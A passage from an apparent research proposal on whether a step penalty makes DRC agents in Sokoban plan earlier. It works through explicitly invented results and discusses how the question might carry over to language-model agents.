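The following numbers are invented to show how the analysis would work. They represent averages over eight seeds after 250 million steps at γ = 0.997. The probe and edit scores are given in percentage points above their controls.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Equivalent bonus | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan after three ticks | 28 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
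| Plan before first push | 58 | 59 | 58 | 57 |
| Success of edits | 44 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Pacing before first push (steps) | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Planning effect | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Success after a new wall (%) | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |

Suppose the plan scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The 95% confidence interval for a difference between two conditions is then the observed difference plus or minus 3.2 points. Just before the first push, the interval for the penalty's effect on the plan score runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points. This is within the 7-point limits, which rules out a substantial change in either direction. If the edit scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their interval runs from −4.4 to +6.4, which is also within the limits for that score. These results rule out effects large enough to matter under either hypothesis, that the penalty causes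 planning or that it favours hasty heuristics.

However, the plan after three ticks improves by 3.8 to 10.2 points, and pacing falls by about half. The penalty therefore has an effect at a fixed discount, which rules out the fourth hypothesis and leaves only the second, that the penalty moves planning from extra steps into ticks. The equivalent bonus gives almost the same results as the penalty, and the fixed-length control gives almost the same results as no penalty. The change must therefore come from the incentive to finish early, not the repeated negative reward.

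Comparing the networks at equal success could still overturn this conclusion. The conclusion would hold if their early plans differed by 6 points there, but a difference of only 1 point would mean that the penalty had mostly made the networks learn sooner. If every measure were also the same for all penalties at γ = 0.97, that result, taken alone, would support the fourth hypothesis, even though the penalty matters at the other discount.

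The game with undo could be an exception. If adding a penalty raised the score before the first push from 40 to 51 in that game, and edits improved as well, we could conclude that the penalty causes planning there. The natural explanation would be that mistakes have severe enough consequences to make networks plan without a penalty in ordinary Sokoban, but not in the game with undo.

### Beyond Sokoban and the DRC

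A clear result would apply mainly to the DRC. The ResNet and the looped network gain nothing from pacing, so a step penalty would probably do little to change when they plan. The penalty might still affect whether they learn to plan at all, but testing that would require repeating the experiment on them. Bush and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

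Language models differ even more, because they have learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Paglieri and colleagues found that whether planning helped depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to an existing model, agents that could write plans scored lower (0.210) than agents that could not (0.274). When they first trained the model on examples, with plans for the planning agents and without plans for the others, the planning agents scored higher (0.387 compared with 0.298). A step penalty could likewise have a different effect on a model that already plans than on a DRC that starts with random weights.

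An experiment on a language-model agent would also have to separate penalties on actions in the environment from penalties on tokens. Repeating the full design would take a lot of computation. Most of Paglieri and colleagues' runs took 24 to 48 hours on eight H100 processors, so 176 such runs would need about 34,000 to 68,000 processor-hours. A smaller study could compare two step penalties without penalizing written plans, then probe for future actions that the agent has not written down.
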